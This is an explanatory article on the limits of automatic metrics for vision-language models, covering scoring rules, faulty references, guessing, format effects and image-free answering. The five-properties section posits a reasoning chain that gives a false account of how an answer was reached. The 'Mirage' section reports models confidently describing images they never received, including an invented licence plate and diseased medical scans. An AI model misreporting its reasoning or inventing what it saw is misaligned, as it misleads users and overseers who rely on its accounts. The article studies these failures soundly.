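# Limits of automatic metrics for vision-language models: reasoning, human preference and the case for human evaluation

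## What do automatic scores of vision-language models measure?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and operate software from screenshots. Most published comparisons of these models use automatic scores. A program asks the model a fixed set of questions about images, compares each final answer with a stored one, and reports the share that match. The score usually does not depend on the steps the model writes before its answer or on what readers think of the response. Researchers have therefore asked how much people can infer about a model's reasoning from a high score, and where human evaluation has to supplement it.

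### From an image to an answer

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model (VLM) into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. The encoder cuts the image into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called an image token. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a projection layer then maps the image tokens into the space the language model uses for words, so that the model can process both together.

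The language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has written so far. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain, before or alongside the answer. The model generates this chain token by token, just as it generates the answer, so the chain is more output text rather than a log of the model's internal computation.

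In 2015, Antol and colleagues introduced visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question about an image. A VQA benchmark consists of images, questions, one or more reference answers per question (the answers stored as correct) and a scoring rule.

One question in Chartography, a benchmark of professional charts built by the data company Surge AI, uses a paediatric growth chart, which plots height against age with one curve for each percentile. The model must give the 50th-percentile height for a four-year-old girl to the nearest 0.5 cm, and the reference answer is 100.5 cm. A person would find age four on the horizontal axis, go up to the curve marked 50 and read across to the height.

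### The scoring rules

Exact match is the simplest rule. It gives a score of 1 if the text of the model's final answer is identical to one of the reference answers, and 0 otherwise. Programs often convert the text to lowercase and remove punctuation first, but "100.5 cm" and "100.5 centimetres" still don't match.

A benchmark can accept numerical answers within a set tolerance instead of requiring an exact match. Surge AI criticises earlier chart benchmarks for applying the same percentage margin to every chart, however finely a person can read it. On the growth chart, a 5% margin around 100.5 cm would accept answers from about 95.5 to 105.5 cm, so a model that read a neighbouring curve by mistake could still pass. In Chartography, the experts who write the tasks set a separate range for each chart. They accept 100 to 101 cm for the growth chart, while the range for a contour map of wind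 speeds might be 140 to 150 mph.

VQA Accuracy, which Antol and colleagues created for the task, is a softer form of exact match that uses answers from ten people for each question. It is based on the formula min(matches/3, 1), where "matches" is the number of people who gave the same answer as the model. The program leaves out each of the ten human answers in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. This makes model scores comparable with human scores, since an annotator's answer can only be compared with the other nine.

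| References that match, out of ten | What the ten subsets of nine contain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nine subsets with one match, one with none | (9 × 1/3 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.3 |
| 2 | eight subsets with two matches, two with one | (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6 |
| 3 | seven subsets with three matches, three with two | (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.9 |
| 4 or more | every subset with at least three matches | 1.0 |

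The fractions measure how many annotators agree with the model, which can differ from how accurate its answer is. Suppose ten people read the growth chart, three write "100.5" and four write "100". The answer "100" then scores 1.0, and the more exact reading scores 0.9. If the annotators split six to four on a yes-or-no question, both answers score 1.0. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) reports that VQA Accuracy was still the primary metric eight years after the task appeared.

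Multiple choice avoids the problem of wording because the benchmark supplies the options and the program only checks which letter the model picks. However, with four options, random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. Benchmarks also differ in how much of the choice the model has to reproduce. Ghosh and colleagues removed the image tokens partway through the models' layers and tested the models with the letter alone and with the letter plus the text of the answer. As they removed the tokens at earlier layers, accuracy fell smoothly for the letter alone and much further for the letter plus text, so the apparent importance of the image depended partly on how much text had to match.

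Captions and long answers rarely match a reference word for word, so researchers measure how many words and phrases they share. For each length from one to four words, BLEU, a metric from machine translation, computes the proportion of word sequences in the model's text that also occur in the references. It combines the four proportions by a geometric mean and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE, first used for summaries, puts more weight on how much of the reference the model's text covers. CIDEr, a metric for image captions, gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset and rewards agreement with several references at once. All three metrics compare wording rather than meaning. If a model writes "The height is 110.5 cm" and the reference is "The height is 100.5 cm", four of the five words and two of the four word pairs match, even though the height is wrong.

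Embedding similarity compares texts as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A separate language model converts each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). BERTScore compares individual tokens this way, and Sentence-BERT compares whole sentences. When a question has several references, Mañas and colleagues take the highest similarity. A paraphrase can score well, but so can a sentence that differs from the reference by one decisive word.

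The most flexible scorer is a judge model, a language model or VLM that scores other models' responses. LAVE, a metric proposed by Mañas and colleagues, uses a judge with reference answers. The program first discards references that occur less than a quarter as often as the most common one. It then builds a prompt from a task description, eight worked demonstrations, the question, the remaining references and the model's answer. The judge writes a short rationale and a rating *r* of 1, 2 or 3, which the program converts to a score of (r − 1)/2, that is 0, 0.5 or 1. Such a judge can accept "one hundred and a half centimetres" for the growth chart, which no string comparison would, but it also makes errors of its own.

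LAVE's judge compares an answer with reference answers written by people, without access to the image. Mañas and colleagues tried adding a description of the image to the prompt and found no significant benefit. They tested the metric against ratings from people who saw the image and the question but no reference answers. The judge and a rater could therefore agree on a verdict even though only the rater had checked the answer against the image.

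The references need not come from people. In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues used the unmodified model's own output as the reference to test whether their intervention had changed that output. Exact match worked equally well there. It measures agreement with the stored reference, which shows correctness only if the reference is correct.

### Five properties of a response

A response to an image question can be good in some respects and bad in others. The growth chart gives an example for each respect.

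| Property | Meaning | A response that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The final answer agrees with the reference answer. | The model answers 110.5 cm. |
| Grounded | The claims that the steps make about the image are true of the image. | The model places age four one gridline too far right and reads the height one gridline too low. The errors cancel, and it answers 100.5 cm. |
| Consistent | The reasoning chain supports the final answer. | The steps arrive at 104 cm, but the model answers 100.5 cm. |
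| Faithful | The chain reports what in fact produced the answer. | The model recalls 100.5 cm from a growth table in its training data, and writes an account of tracing the curve. |
| Preferred | People choose the response when they compare it with others. | The model answers "100.5 cm" and nothing else, and readers choose a response that also explains what a percentile is. |

Exact match gives 0 to the answer of 110.5 cm and 1 to every other response in the table. The score depends only on *a* and *R*, so two responses with the same final answer must get the same score, whatever their reasoning chains contain. Multiple choice uses the same function with a letter in place of *a*. VQA Accuracy and numerical tolerances change how close *a* must be to the references and how much partial credit it earns, but they still use only *a* and *R*.

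Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to check. A reader can check whether a chain is grounded by comparing it with the chart, and can check consistency without the chart. But the recalled answer in the table may come with a chain that describes the image correctly at every step and leads logically to 100.5 cm. A reader could not tell from that chain that the model had recalled the answer. Detecting this requires testing the model, for example by changing the image and checking whether the answer changes too.

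Scoring an answer only as right or wrong also discards information about how a model failed. In its analysis of failures on Chartography, Surge AI repeatedly found that a model had identified the right curve, chosen the right formula and described the right calculation, then misread one value and missed the accepted range. Such an answer scores 0, the same as a wrong random guess. The difference matters to someone trying to improve a model or deciding whether to let it read charts under supervision. Surge AI's experts write a full walkthrough of the visual and computational steps for each task, which a grader could use to tell these failures apart, but the accepted range applies only to the final answer.

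An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues gives some evidence that the reasoning chain and the answer can change by different amounts in real models too. They stopped the processing of image tokens at earlier and earlier layers. The model always chose its most probable next token, so chance could not explain differences in the output. The intermediate reasoning changed more than the final answers did, so recording only the answers would have underestimated the effect.

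The remaining scoring families are less strictly tied to the final answer, since a researcher can use them to score any text, including a reasoning chain. However, comparing a chain with a reference chain by BLEU or embeddings would reward similar wording, and a sound chain may follow different steps. Of these scorers, only a judge model can answer direct questions about grounding or consistency, and it needs the image and the chain to do so. Usually it compares an answer with a reference without being given the image or the chain.

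### Why automatic scores dominate

The practical case for automatic scoring is strong. Mañas and colleagues call human evaluation the most reliable method for generative models, but also costly and hard to scale. For their test set alone, they collected ratings for nine pairings of a model with a dataset, with 2,450 questions per pairing and five raters per answer, or about 110,000 judgements in total. Those judgements cover only four models, which newer ones soon replaced, and each new model needs a new round of ratings. With exact match, scoring a new model costs little more than running it.

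Automatic rules are also repeatable. The same answer and references always give the same score, although the model itself may answer differently on a second run. Human raters, by contrast, disagree. After filtering out low-quality ratings, Mañas and colleagues measured agreement among their raters at 62.0 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 0 is the level of chance and 100, on their scale, is perfect agreement. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous questions and answers. This somewhat weakens the objection to human raters, because a string comparison gives a definite score on an ambiguous question only by applying a fixed rule.

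Some research would hardly be possible without automatic scores. Ghosh and colleagues studied three families of models, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and varied the layer at which they removed the image tokens. Each change of layer produced a new set of outputs to score. They used exact match for VQA, and semantic similarity, BLEU and ROUGE for captions. These metrics are fairly typical of practice in 2026.

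Comparability is perhaps the advantage that matters most to developers. A laboratory can run a rival's model on the same questions, apply the same scoring rule, and report the two percentages side by side.

### What the late-2026 releases report

The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page covers fourteen benchmarks, most of them for coding, research and office work. Only one, Chartography, is devoted to questions about images. Without tools, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on it, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.0%. The table gives no margins of error, so the small differences between these three scores mean less than their lead over Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 44.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision as one of the areas of improvement.

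Scores have risen quickly. When Surge AI presented Chartography, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 45%. The company had built the benchmark because older ones no longer separated the leading models. Scores were around 90% on CharXiv and above 80% on ChartMuseum, and many of the remaining misses seemed to come from errors in the reference answers. Surge AI sells data and has an interest in new benchmarks, but the scores it cites leave little room for improvement. General tests of image reasoning are still used. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on Claude Opus 5, lists MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of college-level questions with images, among the tests on which that model came first.

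OpenAI emphasizes using images to carry out tasks. The headings of its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional work, computer use, web design, code and cybersecurity, but none covers questions about images. For the preceding model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld among the computer-use results. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model must locate an element in a screenshot, and a program checks whether the chosen point falls inside the right area. In OSWorld, the model performs a task on a computer, and a program checks the state of the machine afterwards. Both benchmarks need vision, and both score the outcome, as exact match scores an answer.

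The coverage of these releases does include human grading of work that has no reference answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports ratings from AA-3D, a test of how well models build interactive 3D experiences. The graders put GPT-6.2 Astra first with 1318 points and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 1271.

Anthropic's table gives two kinds of score for the same office work on one benchmark, AA-Briefcase. Claude Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 61.2%. But Opus 5.5 had the higher Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, at 1800 against 1785 for Fable 5.2.

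## When do automatic scorers get an answer wrong?

Rubrics and head-to-head ratings are still uncommon for questions about images. In most VQA benchmarks, only a program checks whether the final answer is correct. It may reject a good answer because of its wording, or give credit for a wrong answer or a lucky guess. Some of these errors come from the scoring rule, but others come from the reference answers, so a better rule does not remove them.

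### Correct answers that score zero

In 2023, Mañas and colleagues compared VQA Accuracy with human verdicts on about 22,100 answers, each judged by five people. For the models of that time, the metric was mostly too strict. In 3,601 cases (16.33%), at least four of the five people accepted the answer but it scored 0 or 0.3. The opposite error, a score above 0.5 for an answer that at most one person accepted, occurred in 379 cases (1.72%).

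They also sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by hand, 100 from each of four model-dataset pairs. An answer could belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Why the answer failed to match | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several valid answers | What are the sticks for? "balance", "pushing", "skating" | 34.25% |
| Too much or too little detail | "on the right" against "right" | 27.75% |
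| Synonym | "no entry" against "do not enter" | 21.0% |
| Very broad or bad question, or a generic answer | How many sheep are there? "many" | 18.0% |
| The human raters were wrong | | 8.25% |
| Same word stem or different formatting | "rectangular" against "rectangle" | 5.75% |
| More general or more specific term | "playing video games" against "playing wii" | 5.0% |
| The model answered "unknown" | | 3.75% |
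| The question could refer to several objects | What kind of sign is this? (several signs in view) | 2.0% |

Adding synonyms and normalising word endings would fix part of this, but would do little for the largest category, where the references may not contain the valid answer in any wording. The raters were wrong in 8.25% of the 400 cases, so VQA Accuracy correctly rejected some of the answers.

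Embedding similarity compares meaning instead of spelling, but it is weak at distinguishing opposites. Language models learn a word's vector from the words around it, and "left" and "right" occur in almost the same sentences, so their vectors tend to be close. BERTScore pairs each token with its most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities, so the rest of the sentence can hide the small difference that remains. Suppose the reference is "the man on the left" and the model answers "the man on the right". If the four shared words each have a similarity of about 1 and "left" and "right" have a similarity of 0.8, the average is (4 × 1 + 0.8)/5 = 0.96. A correct paraphrase with fewer shared words could easily score lower. The same problem occurs with negation, as in "there is a dog" and "there is no dog".

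LAVE, the judge-based metric from the same work, handles many of these cases because its judge is given the question and the references together. In one example, the question was which country a pictured flag belonged to, the references were "usa" and "united states of america", and the model answered "american". VQA Accuracy gave this answer 0. LAVE gave it full credit, and the judge's written explanation was that "american" meant the same as "usa" in this context. In development tests with the open model Flan-T5 as judge, increasing the number of worked demonstrations in the prompt from one to eight raised the correlation with human ratings from 59.07 to 66.74.

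The table gives Spearman rank correlations with the human ratings. A value of 100 means that the metric and the people rank the answers in the same order, and 0 means no relation. The middle column is for BLIP-2 with no training on the dataset in question, and the last is for BLIP fine-tuned on a different VQA dataset.

| Metric | All answers | BLIP-2 on VG-QA | Fine-tuned BLIP on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
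| VQA Accuracy | 60.13 | 41.19 | 84.85 |
| BERTScore | 31.47 | 11.73 | 72.14 |
| Sentence-BERT | 56.61 | 42.10 | 77.65 |
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 68.91 | 60.19 | 83.63 |

Both embedding metrics did worse overall than the string comparison they were meant to improve on. LAVE's advantage was large on VG-QA, which has only one reference answer per question, but disappeared for fine-tuned BLIP, which gave more wrong or incomplete answers. String comparison is good at rejecting such answers, while LAVE's judge sometimes accepted them. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to what kind of sink the picture showed.

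Those judges are now old, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a newer one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Claude Fable 5.2 then looked for unfair rejections by reading one rejected response from each of the 1,492 question-model pairs that had at least one. About 3% of the rejected answers seemed correct or defensible, or roughly 0.3% of all responses. The check covered only rejected answers, so it doesn't estimate how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

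Even multiple-choice scoring can depend on wording, because the program has to find the chosen letter in the model's text. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova et al., 2026) compared a letter parser with a judge model on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions. The two scorers agreed on every answer from two of the three VLMs. They disagreed on 229 answers from the third, GPT-5-nano, which replied in free prose on about 10% of the questions. On a leaderboard that used the parser, this difference in format would have looked like a difference in ability.

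### Faulty reference answers

In *Robin*, Roger, Humane and colleagues (2025) checked benchmark reference answers because their own VLMs had similar scores despite differing in size and in the quality people saw in them. They also collected human preferences for this reason. In 100 random questions from GQA, a benchmark about objects and their relations in photographs, they found 9 wrong reference answers. In 100 questions from TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, they found 5 where the fault was in the question rather than the reference answer, because it either did not require reading the text or was too vague to have one clear answer.

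A sample of 100 leaves wide margins of error. The 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share found in the sample and *n* is the sample size. This gives 0.09 ± 0.056, or 3.4% to 14.6%, for GQA and 0.7% to 9.3% for TextVQA. Roger and colleagues concluded that two models within 3 points of each other on GQA could well be equally good.

Wrong reference answers can put the weaker of two models ahead, but only if the errors favour that model. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 90 of them with a wrong reference, and that model A answers 85% correctly and model B 82%, on sound and faulty questions alike. On the 910 sound questions, A gets about 774 right and B about 746. On the other 90, a correct answer scores 0. If neither model repeats a wrong reference, the scores are 77.4% and 74.6%. Both are too low, and the gap has shrunk from 3 points to 2.8, but A is still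 ahead. To overtake A, B would have to match the wrong references on about 30 more of the 90 questions than A does.

A lead of 1 point is less secure, since about 10 such matches would cancel it. One model could gain these matches if it had learned the annotators' habits from training data labelled by the same people. If only 34 questions are faulty, the low end of the interval, reversing the 3-point lead would take nearly all of them. The error rate therefore limits how wrong the ranking could be, but the actual error depends on whether the models fail differently on the faulty questions.

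Results from image classification suggest that model rankings are fairly robust to wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) re-scored 103 classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. About half of the benchmark comes from the ImageNet dataset, for which people have since produced new labels. By those labels, 32% of the images in that half had no correct answer stored. Scoring only against objects that people had found in the images gave nearly the same order of models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.93, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but 26% of the answers originally marked wrong became correct and 13% of those marked correct became wrong.

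Wrong references are a bigger problem on hard questions, since a question can look hard only because its reference is wrong. Guo also examined 50,000 questions from VQA v2, treating the most common of the ten human answers as the official one. On 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the annotators had given that answer. The share was 66% among the questions that all six tested VLMs failed. A disputed answer can still be correct, so these figures measure disagreement, not proven error. They do show that a developer who builds a harder benchmark by keeping the questions current models get wrong can end up with a larger share of disputed answers.

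Human checking can remove many flawed questions from a benchmark. In AdVQA, which consists of questions that had fooled earlier models, only 10.5% of questions had disputed answers. Guo had expected a higher share than in VQA v2, and suggests the share was low because AdVQA's builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid. This checking can take substantial work. Kelly and colleagues also started from questions that some model had failed, grouped into families of close variants. They dropped families that people found too hard, then audited the remaining 251 and removed 115 for ambiguity, wrong references, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

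Newer benchmarks do not reliably contain fewer errors than older ones. *DatBench* (DatologyAI team, 2026) took questions that all 27 of its test models had failed and used GPT-5.2 to check them against the stored answers. The team discarded 24.3% of MMMU-Pro and 17.2% of ChartQA Pro as ambiguous, mislabelled or unreadable at the given resolution, and 42.07% of a group of spatial benchmarks, mainly because of low resolution. These shares probably include some sound questions, because the team deliberately discarded doubtful cases and a judge model may mistake a specialised question for a bad one. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) reports an audit of POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object appears in an image, in which nearly one in ten labels were wrong or ambiguous. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether a dining table mostly hidden under plates counts as present.

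Looking for questions where strong models agree with each other but disagree with the reference answer is a good way to choose which ones people should review first, but it can't replace the review. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 such questions on MMStar, or 8.9% of the benchmark. They call these only candidate errors, because models make the same mistakes. When two of their three models were both wrong, the two chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

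### Lucky answers

Multiple choice gives credit for lucky guesses. DatologyAI tested how much the options help by removing them from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and having a judge model compare the free-form answers with the reference answers. Its models, all fairly small, averaged 77.56% with the options and 40.53% without them.

Guessing explains only a small part of that drop. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 77.56% corresponds to *k* = 70.1%, which leaves 30 points to explain. Models can eliminate implausible options or recognise an answer that they would not have produced. The judge may also have rejected some valid free answers. Recognising the right label in a list is a real ability, but it is easier than naming it, and people who use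 VLMs seldom supply a list.

Circular evaluation is a stricter test that presents the same question several times with the options rotated and gives credit only if the model is right every time. With four options and four rotations, a model that guesses independently each time has a 1 in 256 chance of getting credit for a question. This removes most of the reward for guessing and for favouring one position.

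Circular evaluation does not remove the influence of format. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, used it and changed only how the options looked: letters or numbers, dots or brackets, line breaks or commas. They tried 48 combinations on seven models and five datasets. On A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about images, one model ranked second-lowest with one format and first with another, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points.

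Part of the cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers split "(A)", the style MMMU and MMMU-Pro use, into "(A" and ")", so the letter never appears as its own token. Four of the seven models lost between 5 and 43 points on average under formats where this happened. Newer models in the study varied less. GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% on V*Bench, a test of finding small details, and beat GPT-5.2-nano under all 48 formats. A 4-point spread would not overturn a 10-point lead, but it is larger than many of the differences that developers report between leading models.

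Changes in wording matter too. The French-language study *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage* (Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh, 2026) tested two older models on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with and without images. One protocol presented each question with its options in every possible order, so a question with four options appeared 24 times. The other used five rephrasings of each question, written by ChatGPT-3.5 and checked by hand. The consistency score is the percentage of variants on which the model gave the same answer as on the original question.

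| Model | Accuracy, reordered options | Consistency, reordered options | Accuracy, reworded questions | Consistency, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 91.53% | 89.07% | 90.28% | 87.48% |
| MM-CoT | 90.96% | 94.12% | 91.39% | 91.77% |

The accuracies are almost equal, but MM-CoT changes its answer less often. When their answers were inconsistent, the models were still right about half the time (46% to 60%, depending on the model and the test), and ordinary accuracy gives full credit for those correct answers. Consistency can't serve as a score by itself, because about 4% to 6% of the consistent answers were wrong and a model can be consistently right without using the image.

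The strongest current models depend less on luck. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and estimated how often a model would be right at least once in four tries, and how often in all four. For GPT-6.2 Astra the two figures were 97.9% and 97.5%, so its result on a given question rarely changed between tries. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, they were 83.6% and 52.6%. In a single run, Flash-Lite therefore gets credit for many answers that it would get wrong on another try.

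Models sometimes failed on close variants of questions they could answer. Each family in the benchmark has four versions of a question that require the same skill but differ in names, layouts or details. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each. When one of the top twelve models failed in a family, it usually got only one version wrong, which suggests that it had the skill but could not apply it to every picture or phrasing. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on those with images.

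### Where simple scoring is adequate

String comparison does better when answers have one usual form. The benchmark *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge of facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but little known elsewhere. Some questions are text only, and others are about photographs, such as which singer or cave a picture shows. Most answers are short noun phrases, and many are names. Two native speakers judged each answer, and the researchers compared these judgments with automatic scores.

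They measured whether the metric ranks whole models as people do and whether it separates correct from incorrect individual answers. The table gives both results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters, which makes it more tolerant of differences in word endings.

| Metric | Ranking models, text | Ranking models, images | Single answers, text | Single answers, images |
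|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.867 | 0.550 | 0.594 | 0.409 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.833 | 0.761 | 0.477 | 0.370 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.807 |

For text questions, counting shared characters ranked the models nearly as people did. Libovický and colleagues attribute this to the names in the answers, since a wrong name usually shares little text with the right one. This result makes the metrics look somewhat better than they are, because each ranking covered only a few models and the best text model often led by 15 to 20 points. For questions about images, agreement with people fell for the string metrics but stayed high for the judge. The judge also made errors on text questions. In about 5% of all answers it accepted one that people had rejected, and in about 4% it rejected one that people had accepted.

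Simple scoring is adequate for ranking models whose scores are far apart if the answers are names, option letters or numbers with a sensible range, and every model replies in the expected format. Fine-tuned BLIP did reply in the expected format, and VQA Accuracy matched human judgments of its answers as well as LAVE did. When models are only a few points apart, developers can check the ranking by repeating the test with other option formats and reviewing the reference answers to questions on which the models differ. String overlap is a poor guide to whether an individual answer about an image is correct, even on a benchmark where many answers are names.

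## Does a correct answer show that the model used the image?

Even perfectly accurate scoring doesn't show how the model arrived at an answer. The model may have used the image, or it may have worked out the answer from the question, the options and what it learned in training. Researchers test this by removing, replacing or partly covering the image and checking whether the answer changes.

### Answering without the image

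*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Each benchmark was run with and without the images, using the same prompts, and the models were not told when the images were missing. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

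The models often did not mention that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a response in which a model describes an image it never received and expresses no doubt. They wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images and had GPT-5 check the responses for mirages. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. The medical images it invented tended to show disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could lead to a false alarm.

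If a model answers correctly without the image, the question can be answered without it, but the model may still use the image when it has one, just as a person who knows that London buses are red may still look at the bus. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, therefore treats the comparison of answers with and without the image only as a proxy for what the model did. The reasoning chain doesn't show whether the model used the image either, since models write convincing descriptions of images they never received.

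The most extreme result comes from Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of four-option questions about chest X-rays. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it had probably not seen the questions before this training. On held-out questions, the trained model beat all the frontier VLMs in the comparison and the average of the radiologists by more than 10%.

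The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) had three radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, read 200 cases, and the best of them scored 77.27%. The residents also had no comparable chance to learn patterns in the questions, which GPT-4o wrote from radiology reports without the X-rays. Pal and colleagues checked 200 questions against the images and found only one mismatch, but this check could not show whether the correct answers were also predictable from the text alone. The text-only model's result is little evidence of whether models or radiologists read X-rays better, but it shows that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without using the X-rays.

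A model's accuracy without the image can also depend on the prompt. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on all three when the model was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes an image is present also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. But the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. Whatever the cause, designers who filter questions by asking for guesses will probably miss some that models can answer without the image.

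Memorization of published questions may partly explain why models can answer correctly without images. The prompts named the benchmark, and in a separate test on two benchmarks, naming it raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. Accuracy would probably be somewhat lower if the prompts didn't name the benchmark.

### Testing the mirage score

Asadi and colleagues summarise their results with the mirage score, *A*₀/*A*₁, where *A*₀ is a model's accuracy without the images and *A*₁ its accuracy with them. The score does not correct for lucky guesses. For example, VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that got 75% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 50/75, or 67%, even though it had learned nothing from the text.

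The guessing model from multiple-choice scoring can correct the mirage score for lucky guesses. If a model has accuracy *A* and each guess is right with probability *c*, the share of questions it answers correctly without guessing is *k* = (*A* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The ratio of *k* without the images to *k* with them is (*A*₀ − *c*)/(*A*₁ − *c*), where *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the accuracies without and with the images. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the uncorrected ratio, is 71%. With *c* = 20%, the corrected score is (43.8 − 20)/(61.5 − 20), or 57%.

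The table repeats the calculation for the three models and three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give exact counts.

| Benchmark (options) | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (5) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
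| MedXpertQA-MM (5) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (4) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The average over the nine rows falls from 63% to 47%, which is still high for benchmarks meant to test vision.

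The counts also contradict Asadi and colleagues' claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. For that to be true, every mirage score would have to be above 50%, but Gemini-3-Pro's is below 50% on two benchmarks. The counts may come from a different run. On all three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate model with the images and the least accurate without them, so its lead can't come from being better at answering from text.

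### Why text is often enough

*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to write multiple-choice options that don't give the answer away. Twelve biologists wrote the original questions and detailed answers, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each question. A language model then turned them into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o got 93% of this first version right without the images. Many wrong options were too vague or could be eliminated with general knowledge of biology. Burgess and colleagues built a program to rewrite the questions without these shortcuts, but the 2025 models in the table still got 32% to 45% right without images. Some of this is not a flaw, because some questions ask which experiment to run next, and a good biologist could answer a few of those from the description alone.

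Video benchmarks have the same problem. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks. They also identified four kinds of shortcut that occur in both video benchmarks and training data, using examples from the training dataset Video-R1-260K. Some questions contained the answer in their wording. One asked how a cookie changes after being decorated, and the right answer was that it becomes more colourful. Others needed only general knowledge, such as that a person climbing down a cliff relies on a rope for support. Models could also eliminate absurd options, such as someone pouring cooking oil onto the floor instead of into the wok. In other cases, the model answered as if the video showed a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself, and happened to be right.

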